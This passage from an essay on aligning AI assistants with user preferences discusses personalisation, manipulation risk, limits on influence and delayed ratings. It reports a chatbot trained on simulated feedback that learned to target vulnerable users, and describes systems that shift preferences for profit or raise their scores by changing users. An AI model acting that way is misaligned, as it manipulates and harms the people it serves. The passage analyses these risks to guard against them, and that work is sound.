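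She cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent for personalised models on LaMP, a benchmark with tasks such as writing a headline in an author's style or predicting the rating someone will give a product. The results show that models can learn individual habits and tastes, but not that people are better off when a model satisfies those tastes. Personalisation can still help, for instance when a patient and a doctor need different explanations of the same diagnosis.

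Gârbacea acknowledges that the same knowledge makes manipulation easier. A system with information about someone's values and emotional weaknesses could choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. It might also gradually shift the person's preferences towards whatever is profitable, while appearing only to satisfy them. Even without such a motive, it could make people so comfortable with their current values that they never reconsider them.

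She replies that training everyone's assistant on majority preferences is also a form of manipulation, because it makes people more alike. Uniform answers may well narrow the range of opinions people express. But the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated feedback learned to single out vulnerable users, which a uniform assistant can't easily do. Pointing out the risk of uniformity doesn't reduce this separate risk.

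Her stronger reply is to limit what a model may personalise. She would let it freely adapt its tone, length and level of detail, but require safeguards on sensitive or value-laden topics. Facts, safety information and protection for other people would stay the same whatever the user preferred. Users could inspect, correct and delete what the model had learned about them.

This plan is sensible, but preference satisfaction is no longer its only goal. Someone has to decide which topics are sensitive and which safeguards apply. Gârbacea says that open deliberation and a right to challenge decisions could make these limits legitimate, which is close to what Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose for norms.

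Defenders of preferences are right that the alternatives give power to whoever chooses the standard. A list of what makes a life good, for example, reflects its authors' views. Developers who rely on preferences still make such choices, since they decide whom to ask, what to ask and when. But relying on preferences makes some mistakes easier for users to correct. Someone who dislikes long answers can say so, but can't easily overrule a company's idea of flourishing. That is a good reason to keep standards that don't come from users few and open to challenge, and to leave other matters to the user.

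### Which proposals can work together

Several of the proposals serve different purposes, so a developer could combine them. Written rules can record the norms that people have agreed on for an assistant, and the assistant can follow each user's preferences within those rules. A list of goods fits best as a set of minimum protections, because a system that tried to maximise health or friendship would have to overrule many ordinary choices that protecting a minimum would usually leave alone.

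Delayed ratings are harder to combine with limits on influence. A rating collected after a month can reveal mistakes that the user didn't notice on the first day. But if developers train on it, the system has a month in which it might raise its score by changing the user. A path-specific objective would remove credit for such changes, but to apply it the developer would need to know how an unchanged user would have rated the system. It is simpler to keep some delayed surveys out of training and use them only to check the result. These surveys would still miss changes that the user had come to approve of, so the developer would also need a record of what the user wanted beforehand.

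Strict limits on influence also conflict with teaching and therapy, whose purpose is partly to change people. If influence is measured against having no tutor, a tutoring system would reach its limit by getting a child to enjoy mathematics. A good human tutor is a better baseline, but the developer first has to decide what good tutors do and which changes in a child they should aim for. The limit then depends on norms for the tutor's role, and parents and teachers should have a say in those norms before a company turns them into a numerical limit.
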